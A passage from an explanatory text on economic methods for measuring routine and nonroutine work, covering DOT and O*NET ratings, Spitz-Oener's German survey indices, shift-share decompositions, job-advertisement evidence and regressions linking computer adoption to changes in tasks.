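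Suppose, as a simplified example, that 30 percent of workers in 1960 were at level 1, 50 percent at level 2 and 20 percent at level 3, and that each level is scored at the midpoint of its percentile range. Levels 1, 2 and 3 then score 15, 55 and 90. Moving a tenth of the workforce from level 1 to level 2 raises the average score by 4 points, while moving the same number from level 2 to level 3 raises it by 3.5. The size of each step depends on how many people were at each level in 1960, not on how much harder the mathematics is. An earlier version of the study used the raw ratings and reached much the same results, so the results probably do not depend on the conversion.

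As with Spitz-Oener's index, one score can rise without another falling. The five scores averaged 50 in 1960, by construction, then 52.5 in 1980 and 51.2 in 1998.

Researchers can combine several ratings by principal components analysis instead of relying on one. They first rescale each rating to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then calculate the weighted sum that captures as much of the ratings' shared variation as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. For two positively correlated ratings, each weight is about 0.71, so an occupation one standard deviation above average on both ratings gets a combined score of about 1.41.

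Combining ratings reduces the effect of random errors in any one of them. But the combined score measures whatever the ratings have in common, which may not be what the researcher wants. If ratings for finger dexterity and manual dexterity were both high mainly in the skilled crafts, the combined score would largely measure craft skill, even if the researcher labeled it "routine manual".

O\*NET has far more ratings than the DOT, so researchers have more choice in which to use. A researcher can form 946 different pairs from the DOT's 44 ratings and 79,800 from the 400 in O\*NET's June 2009 release. Autor has found measures from both databases useful, but calls himself "at best only moderately comfortable" with them because people have so much freedom in how they construct and interpret them.

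### Routine task intensity

Many studies need a single number for each occupation. The most widely used one comes from David Autor and David Dorn (2013), in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs*. They reduced the five categories to three. Their routine score averages the ratings for finger dexterity and set limits, and their abstract score averages those for mathematics and for direction, control and planning. The manual score is the rating for eye-hand-foot coordination. Routine task intensity is then

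RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

This equals the logarithm of the ratio of the routine score to the product of the manual and abstract scores. The following example uses invented scores.

| Occupation | Routine | Manual | Abstract | RTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerk | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Machine operator | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.00 |
| Truck driver | 3 | 6 | 1 | −0.69 |
| Manager | 3 | 1 | 8 | −0.98 |

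Because RTI uses logarithms, multiplying every manual score by ten would lower every occupation's RTI by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. This is useful when the units are arbitrary.

An occupation can have a high RTI without a lot of routine work. The clerk and the operator have the same routine score, and the clerk does more abstract work, yet the clerk's RTI is higher because clerical work needs so little coordination of hand and foot. Halving any occupation's manual score adds 0.69 to its RTI, even if the score was already tiny and the routine work hasn't changed.

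### What "routine" means

All these scores depend on what counts as routine, and the literature uses the word in at least three ways. It can mean that a task is codifiable, so a programmer could write down its rules, that it is repetitive for the person doing it, or that it must meet exact standards. Autor and colleagues define routine tasks by codifiability, but they also write that such tasks require "methodical repetition of an unwavering procedure." The three meanings agree for some jobs but not for others. The entries below are rough judgments for the computers of the 1980s.

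| Activity | Codifiable | Repetitive | Exact standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calculating a ship's position | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Delivering parcels by van | No | Yes | No |
| Playing the violin in an orchestra | No | Sometimes | Yes |

In a 2008 survey, Autor and Handel asked American workers how much of the day they spent on short, repetitive tasks. Managers and professionals reported little such work, as expected. But workers in food service, cleaning and security reported about as much as clerks did, and transportation workers reported substantially more. Driving a van or mopping floors can be repetitive without being codifiable. Autor later called the attempt naive. He suggests asking workers which common tasks they perform and having outside experts judge which of them a machine could do, which is close to what Spitz-Oener did.

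The DOT ratings have a different problem: they may measure neither codifiability nor repetition. Haslberger (2023), in *Rethinking the measurement of occupational task content* (*Economic and Labour Relations Review*), points out that musicians and artisans need a great deal of finger dexterity. Finger dexterity also describes a worker's ability more than a task. In 1960 the average score for routine manual work was 69 among women and 43 among men. Much of this gap may be real, since many women worked as typists, sewers and packers. But a man who fitted wheels to cars all day with a power tool might have scored low, even though his work was repetitive and predictable.

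Haslberger thinks the rating for set limits, tolerances or standards suits low-level clerical and factory jobs, and he suspects that economists chose the ratings with a list of supposedly routine occupations already in mind. His suspicion has some support, since Autor and colleagues did look at average scores by occupation when choosing the ratings. Checking a measure against familiar cases is good practice, but the researcher can't then treat the high scores of clerks and machine operators as a discovery. The DOT also has a rating for repetitive work done according to set procedures, which seems closer to the definition of routine work, but Autor and colleagues used it only in a supplementary check.

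It may be better to measure the components of routine work separately. *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work*, from Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, describes separate indices for repetitiveness and standardization. Neither index directly measures codifiability, but readers can at least see which of the two is changing.

### Disputed activities

Asking about concrete activities avoids some of these problems, but somebody still has to classify the activities. In *Employee Involvement, Technology and Job Tasks*, Francis Green, an economist who helped run the British skills surveys, accepts that many of Spitz-Oener's routine cognitive activities probably are routine, but finds the classification far from certain. People often calculate as part of a larger nonroutine process, such as designing a bridge. Measuring is also hard to classify, since reading a thermometer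 is easy to automate and surveying an old building is harder.

Green also notes that the two leading studies classify arithmetic differently. Spitz-Oener counts calculating as routine cognitive work, while Autor and colleagues measure nonroutine analytic work with a mathematics scale that includes adding and subtracting two-digit numbers. This conflict is limited because simple addition is at the very bottom of that scale, so a job that requires nothing harder gets a low analytic score. But simple arithmetic does not raise the job's routine score either, so the American measure can miss it unless the rating for set limits captures it.

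His other example is selling, which Spitz-Oener counts as interactive although websites now do much of it. This objection is weaker against a study that ends in 1999, because a classification should reflect what computers could do in the period under study, but it would be serious against one that used the same categories for 2020. Even in the earlier period, though, the line between routine and interactive work was blurred. Autor and colleagues list a bank teller's repetitive customer service as routine cognitive work, but a teller who ticked "advising customers" in the German survey would raise the interactive score.

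The classification of a single disputed activity can change a conclusion. In the occupation above, 80 percent of workers calculate and the routine cognitive score is 50. If the share who calculate falls to 40 percent and nothing else changes, the score falls to 40, which fits the routine-task model. If calculating instead belongs in the analytic category, which then has five activities, the same answers leave the routine cognitive score unchanged and lower the analytic score by 8 points, which would seem to contradict the model.

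### European measures and polarization

The definition of routine work matters most for research on job polarization. Suppose clerks earn middling wages and cleaners earn low ones. If a measure rates clerks' jobs as the most routine, technology that replaces routine work should reduce employment in the middle of the pay distribution. If another measure rates cleaners' jobs as the most routine, the same technology should reduce employment at the bottom. A researcher who sees the middle shrink will attribute this to the technology under the first measure and reject that explanation under the second.

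Fernández Macías and Hurley (2017), in *Routine-biased technical change and job polarization in Europe*, used a measure of routine work that emphasizes repetition. It draws on European Working Conditions Survey questions about repetitive hand or arm movements, short repetitive tasks, monotony and, scored in reverse, dealing with unforeseen problems. They found that routine work was most common toward the bottom of the skill range, not in the middle, where the polarization argument requires it to be concentrated.

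Their scores describe combinations of occupation and industry, which spreads about 43,000 respondents thinly across 3,123 groups, or roughly 14 people in each. Haslberger used the same survey but pooled 107,488 workers from 2000 to 2015 into 26 broad occupations. He moved the question about unforeseen problems to a separate index of task complexity, because solving such problems takes creativity, and replaced it with one about meeting precise quality standards. The new question resembles the DOT rating for set limits, which he rejects, but he argues that having to meet a standard is a sign of codified work, while enforcing one on other people is not.

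Haslberger's routine scores agree closely with those of Fernández Macías and Hurley, which account for 87 percent of the variation in his. Autor and Dorn's RTI accounts for only 35 percent. Office clerks score highest of any occupation on RTI but just below the median on Haslberger's measure, while laborers and other unskilled workers score fairly high. He finds it implausible that clerical work is so much more routine than weaving or assembling machinery.

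Part of the disagreement over clerks may reflect a change in their work rather than a difference in measurement. Autor and Dorn's ratings date from 1977, before word processors and personal computers had spread through offices, and clerical work may have become less routine by 2000, as Haslberger acknowledges. His measure also relies heavily on the kind of question that misled Autor and Handel. It is a good guide to how repetitive a job is for the worker, which matters for job quality, but a doubtful guide to what a computer could have done.

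Walo (2023), in *The link between routine tasks and job polarization*, found that studies disagreed on whether routine task intensity explains polarization because they measured routine work differently. He judged all the measures conceptually weak, though some more valid than others, and tentatively concluded that routine task intensity explains polarization only to a limited extent.

### How far the results depend on the ratings

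Autor and colleagues expected critics to call their choice of ratings arbitrary, so they replaced each of four ratings with a composite of four ratings, built with principal components analysis. The routine cognitive composite, for example, combined the "set limits" rating with those for color discrimination, repetitive work and vocational preparation. They then tested again whether tasks had changed more in industries where computer use grew faster.

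The table gives the change in each routine score, in percentile points per decade, associated with an extra 10 percentage points of growth in computer use per decade. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5 percent significance level.

| | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive, single rating | −1.1* | −1.4* | −1.8* |
| Routine cognitive, composite | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.3* |
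| Routine manual, single rating | −0.7 | −0.6 | −2.5* |
| Routine manual, composite | −1.3* | −1.5* | −2.3* |

Every estimate is negative, as the model predicts, so the direction of the result does not depend on the original ratings. The evidence for routine cognitive work before 1990 does depend on them, while the evidence for routine manual work is stronger with the composite. The composite for interactive work rose significantly faster in the 1960s in the industries that later computerized most, although computers can hardly have caused a rise that early. Autor and colleagues concede that "variable choice does matter," but they prefer their original ratings because they match the intended categories better.

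This is a reasonable defense against the charge of picking the only ratings that worked. It answers Haslberger less well, because the composites come from the same database and the same analysts, and combining the DOT's ratings will not create a good measure of codifiability if the DOT has none.

### Checking a task score

A reader can test most task scores without access to the data:

1. Read the items behind the label. "Routine manual" may mean operating a machine, having nimble fingers or making the same arm movement all day.
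2. Change one thing about an imaginary worker and recalculate. If a new planning task lowers the routine score, as it does on the share index, a reported fall in routine work may mean only that jobs have broadened.
3. Look at the occupations with the highest and lowest scores, and find out which component put them there. An office job with a high RTI may owe it to a manual score close to zero.
4. Move the most doubtful activity to another category. For Spitz-Oener's categories this would be calculating or selling. If the main result reverses, it depends on that one decision.
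5. Compare the date of the classification with the period under study. Driving was a safe example of a nonroutine task in 1990 and is a poor one now.
6. See whether the study repeats its analysis with an established measure. Autor recommends this even to researchers who prefer their own, because otherwise nobody can tell whether two studies disagree about the labor market or only about how to measure it.

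## Measuring how tasks changed within occupations

West German workers reported far more analytic and interactive work in 1998/99 than in 1979, and far less routine work. The scores below come from Spitz-Oener's *Are Skill Requirements in the Workplace Rising?* (2004), the discussion paper that preceded her 2006 article. A score of 100 on her index would mean that every worker performed every activity in the category.

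| Task category | 1979 | 1998/99 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | 4.4 | 13.9 | +9.5 |
| Nonroutine interactive | 8.5 | 33.8 | +25.3 |
| Routine cognitive | 36.9 | 22.1 | −14.8 |
| Routine manual | 30.9 | 17.2 | −13.7 |

If the interactive category has five activities, the average worker performed 0.4 of them in 1979 and 1.7 in 1998/99. Over the same period, the average for routine cognitive work fell from 1.5 to 0.9 of four activities. The average for analytic work more than tripled but remained low, at about 0.6 of four activities.

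Some of Spitz-Oener's estimates changed before publication. In the 2004 paper, she attributed around 50 percent of educational upgrading to task changes within occupations, but in the 2006 article she attributed about 36 percent. The 2004 scores therefore show the direction and rough size of the shift more reliably than its exact amount.

### Separating changes within occupations from shifts between them

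To separate within-occupation from between-occupation change, economists use a calculation called a shift-share decomposition. One common version is

change in average score = Σ (change in employment share × mean score) + Σ (change in score × mean employment share)

The symbol Σ stands for the sum over all occupations, and each mean is the average of the first-year and last-year values. The first sum is the between-occupation change and the second is the within-occupation change. The following example uses an invented economy with two occupations.

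| | Clerks | Managers | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment share, first year | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Employment share, last year | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Analytic score, first year | 4 | 20 | 10.4 |
| Analytic score, last year | 12 | 30 | 21.0 |
| Between-occupation change | −0.8 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| Within-occupation change | +4.4 | +4.5 | +8.9 |

Clerks' employment share fell by 0.10 and their mean score was 8, so they contribute −0.8 to the between-occupation change. Their score rose by 8 and their mean employment share was 0.55, so they contribute 4.4 to the within-occupation change. Across both occupations, 8.9 of the 10.6 points, or 84 percent, come from changes within occupations. Some studies use the first year's employment shares instead of the mean shares, which would make the within-occupation change 8.8.

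Spitz-Oener's result for analytic work is very similar. Analytic work rose 9.5 points in about 19 years, or 5.0 points per decade. In the 2004 paper, changes within occupations account for 4.24 of those 5.0 points, or about 85 percent, and employment moving between occupations accounts for 0.77. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017) report in *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* that the decomposition in Spitz-Oener's published article also places nearly all of the change in West German tasks within occupations.

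How much task change researchers find within occupations depends partly on how finely they divide occupations. If typists and bookkeepers share the code "clerk," a shift in employment from typing to bookkeeping counts as a change within an occupation, even though neither job has changed. A classification that separates the two jobs would count it as a shift between occupations.

### Changes in who does the job

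Tasks within an occupation might also change because different people hold the jobs. An employer who hires a graduate as a bookkeeper may give her planning to do because she is good at it, even though the job did not require it before. In that case, as the over-education view would suggest, rising education would cause the task change rather than result from it.

A rough calculation suggests that the growing share of graduates could explain only part of the analytic trend. Dustmann and colleagues found that the share of West German workers with a degree rose by about 10 percentage points between 1975 and 2004. Even if graduates had scored 50 points higher than everyone else on analytic work, that rise would have raised the average score by only 5 points, about half the actual increase. Some of those 5 points would also count as change between occupations, since many graduates entered occupations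 that were already analytic.

As a more direct check, Spitz-Oener repeated her analysis within groups of workers who had the same occupation and level of education, and separately within groups who had the same occupation and similar ages. In both cases, computer use was associated with more analytic and interactive work and less routine work, as it was for occupations as a whole. The pattern therefore does not come only from graduates replacing less educated workers, or from a change in the age of the workforce.

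Comparing people of the same age across waves does not remove differences between generations. Those who were 30 in 1979 were born around 1949, and those who were 30 in 1999 around 1969, so the younger group may have learned different things at school or in an apprenticeship. Following one birth cohort from wave to wave, with new people interviewed each time, avoids this problem, but people take on more planning and supervision as they get older. The two comparisons are most convincing together, since neither aging nor a new generation could easily produce the same shift in both.

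### Changes in the German questionnaire

The most serious objection to the German trends is that the survey questions changed. Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann compared the questionnaires and found differences so large that they may account for some of the apparent change in work.

Workers could choose from as many as 121 tasks in 1979, but only 13 by 1998/99. The survey's designers had mostly merged narrow items into broad ones. Nine items about overseeing and operating machines became two in 1985/86 and one in 1998/99. More than 30 items on making things, such as "spinning, weaving, knitting," eventually became a single item on manufacturing goods. As the list shrank, the share of it devoted to analytic and interactive work grew.

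Merging survey items can change a task score even when the work stays the same. Suppose a man operates one kind of machine in both years. If he ticks one of nine machine items in 1979 and the only machine item on the later list, his score rises from 11 to 100 percent of the listed activities. A researcher can avoid this by counting him as a machine operator in 1979 if he ticks any of the nine, but only if the nine items together cover the same activities as the later one.

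The way interviewers asked about tasks changed too. In 1979, workers marked all the tasks that had recently come up in their job. In the next two waves, they picked from a list the tasks that belonged to their job. In 1998/99, interviewers using computers read out the tasks in random order and asked how often the worker did each one. For that wave, Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann count only tasks done frequently, and they doubt that the switch from paper to computer made much difference. But people may well agree to more items when they have to answer each one than when they scan a list, and a task can belong to a job without being done frequently.

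Some of the reported changes are hard to believe. The share of workers who reported consulting or advising was 21 percent in 1979, 19 percent in 1985/86 and 17 percent in 1991/92, then 54 percent in 1998/99. The share who reported storing or transporting goods rose from 18 to 46 percent between 1985/86 and 1991/92. Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann suggest that public discussion of the service economy and changes in how firms organized work explain most such jumps. If public discussion made people more willing to describe their work as advising, the reported share would rise even if their work stayed the same.

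### Three classifications of the same answers

Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann then tested how far the trends depend on the sorting of items into categories. They identified 22 reasonably comparable tasks, each available in at least two of the five waves from 1979 to 2005/06, and classified them in three ways:

- The research-practice classification follows earlier studies, including Spitz-Oener's.
- Factor analysis groups tasks that the same workers tend to report.
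- Criterion validation compares each task with separate questions about the job, such as whether the work is prescribed in detail and whether the same cycle keeps repeating. A task more common among workers with less routine jobs counts as nonroutine.

The table gives the resulting scores, calculated with Spitz-Oener's formula.

| Category and classification | 1979 | 1985/86 | 1991/92 | 1998/99 | 2005/06 |
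|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic, research practice | 7.8 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 33.2 | 40.2 |
| Analytic, factor analysis | 12.8 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 34.4 | 35.2 |
| Analytic, criterion validation | 15.0 | 19.2 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 40.2 |
| Interactive, research practice | 11.9 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 26.3 | 28.5 |
| Interactive, factor analysis | 9.6 | 17.2 | 21.0 | 20.1 | 17.4 |
| Interactive, criterion validation | 11.9 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 26.3 | 28.5 |
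| Routine cognitive, research practice | 24.6 | 28.6 | 28.8 | 33.9 | 43.9 |
| Routine cognitive, factor analysis | 17.5 | 19.5 | 27.0 | n/a | 44.9 |
| Routine manual, research practice | 22.6 | 20.9 | 28.8 | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| Routine manual, factor analysis | 16.5 | 17.9 | 15.3 | 22.1 | 25.2 |
| Routine manual, criterion validation | 19.0 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 23.5 |

Analytic work grows under every classification. Changes in the items cannot explain the growth up to 1991/92, because the research-practice score uses the same four in all three waves: organizing, researching, working with computers and applying the law. Including computer use would make any link between computers and analytic work partly circular, though Spitz-Oener's own list leaves it out. Without computer use, the average of the other three items still rises from 8.7 to 18.9. The comparison with 1998/99 is weaker because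 only organizing remains of the original four, alongside a new item on gathering information.

Interactive work also grew under two of the three classifications, and the growth doesn't depend entirely on the suspect consulting item. Interviewers asked about teaching, buying and selling, promoting, and negotiating in both 1979 and 1998/99. The average for these four items rose from 9.0 to 19.5. Including consulting makes the rise steeper, from 11.4 to 26.3.

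The routine-task model predicts a fall in routine cognitive work, but none of the three classifications shows one. Criterion validation leaves the category empty, and the other two show an increase. This increase is no more trustworthy than Spitz-Oener's decrease, because the items used to measure it changed between waves. The research-practice score averaged calculating, clerical work and measuring in 1979, only calculating and clerical work in the next two waves, and consisted of measuring alone from 1998/99.

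The individual items don't show the fall either. The share of workers who reported calculating or bookkeeping was 20.5 percent in 1979 and 20.6 percent in 1991/92, after which the item disappeared. Measuring, testing and quality control rose from 18.9 percent in 1979 to 33.9 percent in 1998/99. Spitz-Oener made her own selection of items, so her scores need not match these, but it is hard to see where a decline of 15 points would come from. (For the years after 1999, Antonczyk, Fitzenberger and Leuschner also found routine cognitive work rising.)

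The strange 1991/92 peak in routine manual work comes from the jump in storing and transporting. Without that item, the research-practice score falls from about 22 in 1979 to 19 in 1998/99. Spitz-Oener may therefore be right that routine manual work declined, but her figures show a much larger fall, from 30.9 to 17.2. Within the category, the share of workers operating or controlling machines rose from 10.5 to 22.3 percent.

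Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann prefer criterion validation, and recommend concentrating on the growth of nonroutine work because the survey items that measure it are more numerous and more valid. The recommendation is sound, but criterion validation relies on outside questions that measure how repetitive and closely prescribed a job is, not whether its tasks are codifiable. The finding that people who calculate tend to have less routine jobs therefore does not settle how to classify calculating.

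The wording of the outside questions stayed fairly constant from 1979 to 2005/06, and the answers indicate that jobs became less routine over the period. This is probably the best evidence in the German data that routine work declined, though it concerns repetition and detailed instructions more than whether tasks could be codified.

### How far Spitz-Oener's defenses reach

To guard against changes in the survey, Spitz-Oener used only activities that she considered comparable across waves. She also ran her regressions in first differences, meaning the change in each occupation's score rather than its level, and included time dummies, which give each period its own constant.

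Restricting the list to comparable activities deals with items that appear or disappear between survey waves. It does not help if the wording stays similar but people come to understand it differently, or if a broad item replaces several narrow ones. Taking first differences removes only errors that stay the same from wave to wave, such as a constant tendency to exaggerate.

Time dummies remove anything that raises every occupation's score by the same amount. Suppose new wording adds 10 points to all interactive scores, so clerks' scores rise by 25 points instead of 15 and machine operators' scores by 12 instead of 2. The difference between the two increases is 13 points either way, and a regression with time dummies uses only such differences. Time dummies are therefore a strong defense in testing whether tasks changed more in occupations that computerized faster.

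It does not correct the overall trends or the decomposition, which are not regressions. Survey errors can also inflate the within-occupation part of the decomposition. Employment shares come from counting the people in each occupation, so a new questionnaire barely affects them. If it raises the task scores, nearly all of the false increase appears as change within occupations. Suppose half of the 4.24 points that Spitz-Oener found within occupations came from the questionnaire. The true figures would be roughly 2.12 points within and 0.77 between, and the within-occupation share would fall from 85 to about 73 percent of a much smaller total.

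Time dummies also fail when a change in the questionnaire affects occupations unequally. Office workers are more likely than machine operators to select a general item about advising. If the item adds 15 points to the scores of office occupations and 3 to those of factory occupations, the time dummy removes only the average of 9. The remaining 12-point gap looks like a real difference in how the work changed, and because computers spread quickly through offices, it could also look like an effect of computers. Spitz-Oener's precautions therefore protect her comparisons between occupations better than her totals, but not completely.

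### American job advertisements

Job advertisements provide a check that does not rely on a questionnaire. Atalay and colleagues collected advertisements from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*, and identified the occupation in 4.2 million of them. They took the words in Spitz-Oener's five categories, such as "negotiate" and "bookkeeping," and added words that appear in similar contexts. They counted these words per thousand words of advertising, weighting occupations by their employment in the census.

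| Task category | Mentions per 1,000 words, 1960–64 | Mentions per 1,000 words, 1995–2000 | Share of change within occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | 3.36 | 5.83 | 84% |
| Nonroutine interactive | 4.93 | 7.48 | 83% |
| Nonroutine manual | 2.59 | 2.79 | 230% |
| Routine cognitive | 1.01 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Routine manual | 0.76 | 0.08 | 94% |

If employment shares had stayed as they were in 1960, mentions of nonroutine manual tasks would have risen by about 0.48. They rose by only 0.20 because employment moved away from the occupations where such tasks are mentioned most. The change within occupations was therefore more than twice the total change, which is why the figure is 230 percent.

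Routine cognitive work declined in the American job advertisements, and it declined more steeply in advertisements for office clerks than in those for other jobs. This supports Spitz-Oener on the point where her survey is weakest. In advertisements for managers, words for interactive tasks rose from 9.1 to 11.7 per thousand between 1960 and 2000. In those for production workers, mentions of routine manual tasks fell sharply and mentions of analytic tasks rose.

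The share of the change that occurs within occupations is lower when the researchers divide occupations more finely. In the 2017 draft, the median across the five categories is 91 percent with broad occupational codes, 88 percent with detailed codes and 68 percent with individual job titles. In a later version, *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (2019), Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues extended the series back to 1950, used 7.8 million advertisements and found 88 percent of the change within job titles. They also found that advertisements for newer job titles mention more analytic and interactive tasks than those for older ones, so some of the change within an official occupation comes from new kinds of jobs replacing old ones.

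The newspapers carried few advertisements for construction, production and transport jobs, and came mainly from New York and Boston. The location probably matters little, because in recent online advertisements, tasks in the same occupation differed by at most 0.03 standard deviations between those two cities and the rest of the country. Advertisements also describe only new jobs, but when the researchers used the flow of advertisements to estimate the stock of existing jobs, the median share of task change that occurred within occupations was still 89 percent.

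Changes in the language of advertising are a greater worry. If "coordinate" and "presentation" became fashionable words in the 1980s, employers would use them for jobs that had not changed, and the result would again look like change within occupations. Including words of similar meaning helps when one word replaces another, such as "innovative" for "creative," but not if employers simply started to write more about interactive work. The German survey has a similar weakness, because changes in its questionnaire could also look like changes in tasks. But those changes cannot explain a trend in Boston newspapers, so the agreement between the two sources is good evidence that nonroutine work grew. Their agreement on what counts as routine is less informative, because both use Spitz-Oener's categories.

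### Expert ratings and O\*NET

Change within occupations plays a smaller role when measured with American expert ratings. The most direct way to measure change with these ratings is to match occupations between editions of the DOT, as Autor and colleagues did for 1977 and 1991. But analysts did not update many occupations between the two editions. Atalay and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of mathematics ratings, so occupations' relative positions barely changed.

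Atalay and colleagues calculate that the few changes the DOT records amount to a broad shift within occupations from analytic tasks toward routine manual ones. This contradicts both the advertisements and the German survey. Because the revision was partial, the result may depend heavily on which occupations the DOT's analysts chose to revisit, so it is weak evidence against a shift toward analytic work.

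Researchers can cover a longer period by joining the DOT to O\*NET. Consoli, Marin and colleagues (2023) did this for 1980 to 2010 in *Routinization, Within-Occupation Task Changes and Long-Run Employment Dynamics*. They found that shifts away from routine tasks within occupations account for about a third of the decline in routine work, far below the 91 and 94 percent estimated from newspaper advertisements. The two databases use different questions and scales, so the joined series depends on how well the researchers matched them. Old ratings carried over from one release to the next would make the estimate too low, while changes in advertising language could make the newspaper estimates too high. The true American share probably lies between these estimates.

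By itself, O\*NET can measure only recent change. In *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) restricted each period to workers' answers from a five-year window to avoid mistaking old ratings for new ones. This left 371 occupations with about 60 percent of US employment. For 222 of 244 questions, the change within occupations between 2005 and 2015 was larger than the change from employment shifting between occupations. They cite a similar result for fifteen European countries between 1995 and 2015, where changes within occupations were larger for seven of eight characteristics.

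Part of the reason is that employment shifted little between occupations. Only about 8 percent of workers would have had to change occupation to turn the 2005 distribution of jobs into the 2015 one. Even if all of them had moved to occupations that scored 20 points higher on some characteristic, the average for all workers would have risen by only 1.6 points. The changes within occupations were mostly modest too. The share of workers for whom teamwork was very important rose from 74 to 80 percent, and the share with a lot of freedom to make decisions fell from 72 to 67 percent.

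The share of workers who spent much of their time making repetitive motions rose slightly, from 47.9 to 48.7 percent, even though employment shifted away from occupations with such work. The increase may be only noise, and repetitive motion is a poor measure of codifiable work, so this is weak evidence against the routine-task model. O\*NET usually surveys 20 to 40 workers per occupation. With 30 workers and a true share of about half, the margin of error on the change in one occupation is about 25 points. Averaging over 371 occupations of equal size would reduce the margin to about 1.3 points, still more than the recorded change of 0.8. The teamwork result is much less likely to be noise.

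O\*NET also publishes a list of specific tasks for each occupation. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, compared the 2018 and 2022 lists for occupations they could match one to one. About 46 percent of these occupations had at least some change in their tasks, and dietitians and hand packers were among those whose lists changed most.

Many of the occupations whose task lists stayed the same over the four years may not have been reviewed in that time. Freeman and colleagues report that O\*NET obtains new information for only about 100 of some 900 occupations each year. In four years it would therefore update about 400, or 44 percent, very close to the 46 percent whose lists changed. If O\*NET updates task lists on roughly the same schedule, nearly every occupation it reviewed may have changed in some way. The changes may have been small, though, since adding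 one task is enough for an occupation to count as changed.

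## Testing whether computers caused the change

Tasks in West German workplaces changed as computers spread, but university degrees and new ways of organizing work were also becoming more common. To isolate the role of computers, researchers test whether tasks changed most in the occupations and industries where computer use grew fastest. The routine-task model predicts this pattern, but other causes could also produce it.

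### Spitz-Oener's regression

Spitz-Oener's data cover 79 occupations over three periods, each running from one survey wave to the next. For every occupation and period, she calculated the average yearly change in each task score and in the percentage of workers who used a computer. This gave her 237 observations, with which she estimated

yearly change in task score = constant for the period + b × yearly change in computer use + unexplained part

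The coefficient b is how many points the task score changes for each extra percentage point of computer use. The estimates below appeared in Spitz-Oener's 2006 article, and *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener 2007) reprinted them. The standard error measures sampling uncertainty, and a coefficient about twice as large as its standard error is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

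| Task category | Coefficient b | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| Nonroutine interactive | 0.188 | 0.031 |
| Routine cognitive | −0.312 | 0.105 |
| Routine manual | −0.561 | 0.148 |
| Nonroutine manual | 0.128 | 0.085 |

Suppose computer use grew by 40 percentage points in one occupation and by 10 in another. The coefficients imply that the first occupation's analytic score rose 2.6 points more than the second's and its interactive score 5.6 points more, while its routine cognitive score fell 9.4 points more and its routine manual score 16.8 points more. All four results fit the routine-task model, as does the lack of a significant result for nonroutine manual work.

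In her 2004 paper, Spitz-Oener also calculated how much of the total task change computers could explain. Computer use rose by an average of 2.465 percentage points a year. Multiplying this by 0.086 gives a predicted rise in analytic work of 0.212 points a year. The actual rise within occupations was 0.425 points a year, so computers appear to explain half of it.

By the same arithmetic, computers would account for 274 percent of the decline in routine manual work. The predicted fall is 1.38 points a year, while the actual fall within occupations was about 0.5. Over 19 years, the predicted fall adds up to 26 points, from a starting score of 30.9, so computers alone would have removed most routine manual work from West German jobs. Something else must then have added almost 0.9 points a year, and the regression does not identify what it was.

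The coefficient b is estimated from differences between occupations, because the constant for each period absorbs the average change. Multiplying b by the average growth in computer use therefore assumes that computers had no effect on occupations that did not adopt them. Suppose computers led firms to move some machine work from technicians to laborers, so that technicians' routine manual scores fell by 5 points and laborers' rose by 5. The gap between them would change by 10 points, and the estimated effect of computers would be a large decline in routine manual work, even though the total amount had not changed.

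The figure of one half for analytic work depends on the same assumption and is also imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 86 percent, counting only the sampling error in b. The coefficients are better evidence that tasks and computer use changed together than of how much task change computers caused.

The pattern also held among workers with the same occupation and level of education. But when Spitz-Oener related task changes to earlier growth in computer use, the association with analytic tasks disappeared. Computers may have changed analytic work within the six or seven years between waves, in which case a lag of this length would miss the effect. The test still matters, because finding that computers came first would have been good evidence against the possibility that analytic work attracted computers.

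### Computers and tasks in American industries

Autor and colleagues began with a prediction about which industries would adopt computers. For each of 140 industries, they calculated routine work as a share of all task input in 1960, using the DOT ratings. They then ranked the industries by the percentage of their workers who used a computer in 1997, which should closely reflect adoption since 1960 because hardly anyone used one then. The result was

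percentile rank in computer use = −24.56 + 1.85 × routine share in 1960

An industry with the average routine share, 40 percent, has a predicted rank of 49 in computer adoption. One with a share of 50 percent has a predicted rank of 68, which corresponds to about 13 percentage points more workers using computers. The standard error of the coefficient is 0.48, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance. But the routine share accounts for only 10 percent of the variation in computer adoption, so many industries adopted far more or fewer computers than their routine share predicts.

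Next, they tested whether tasks changed more in the industries where computer use grew fastest between 1984 and 1997. Routine work declined more in those industries from the 1970s onward, at least with the original DOT ratings. The table shows how much more nonroutine work changed, in percentile points per decade, for each extra 10 percentage points of growth in computer use per decade. An asterisk marks significance at the 5 percent level.

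| | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | 0.7 | 0.9* | 1.4* | 1.2* |
| Nonroutine interactive | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.7* | 1.5* |

The 1960s serve as a check. If the industries that later computerized were already changing in the same way before they had many computers, something other than computers probably caused the change. Autor and colleagues find it reassuring that later computerization has no significant relationship with changes in any of the four task categories during the 1960s.

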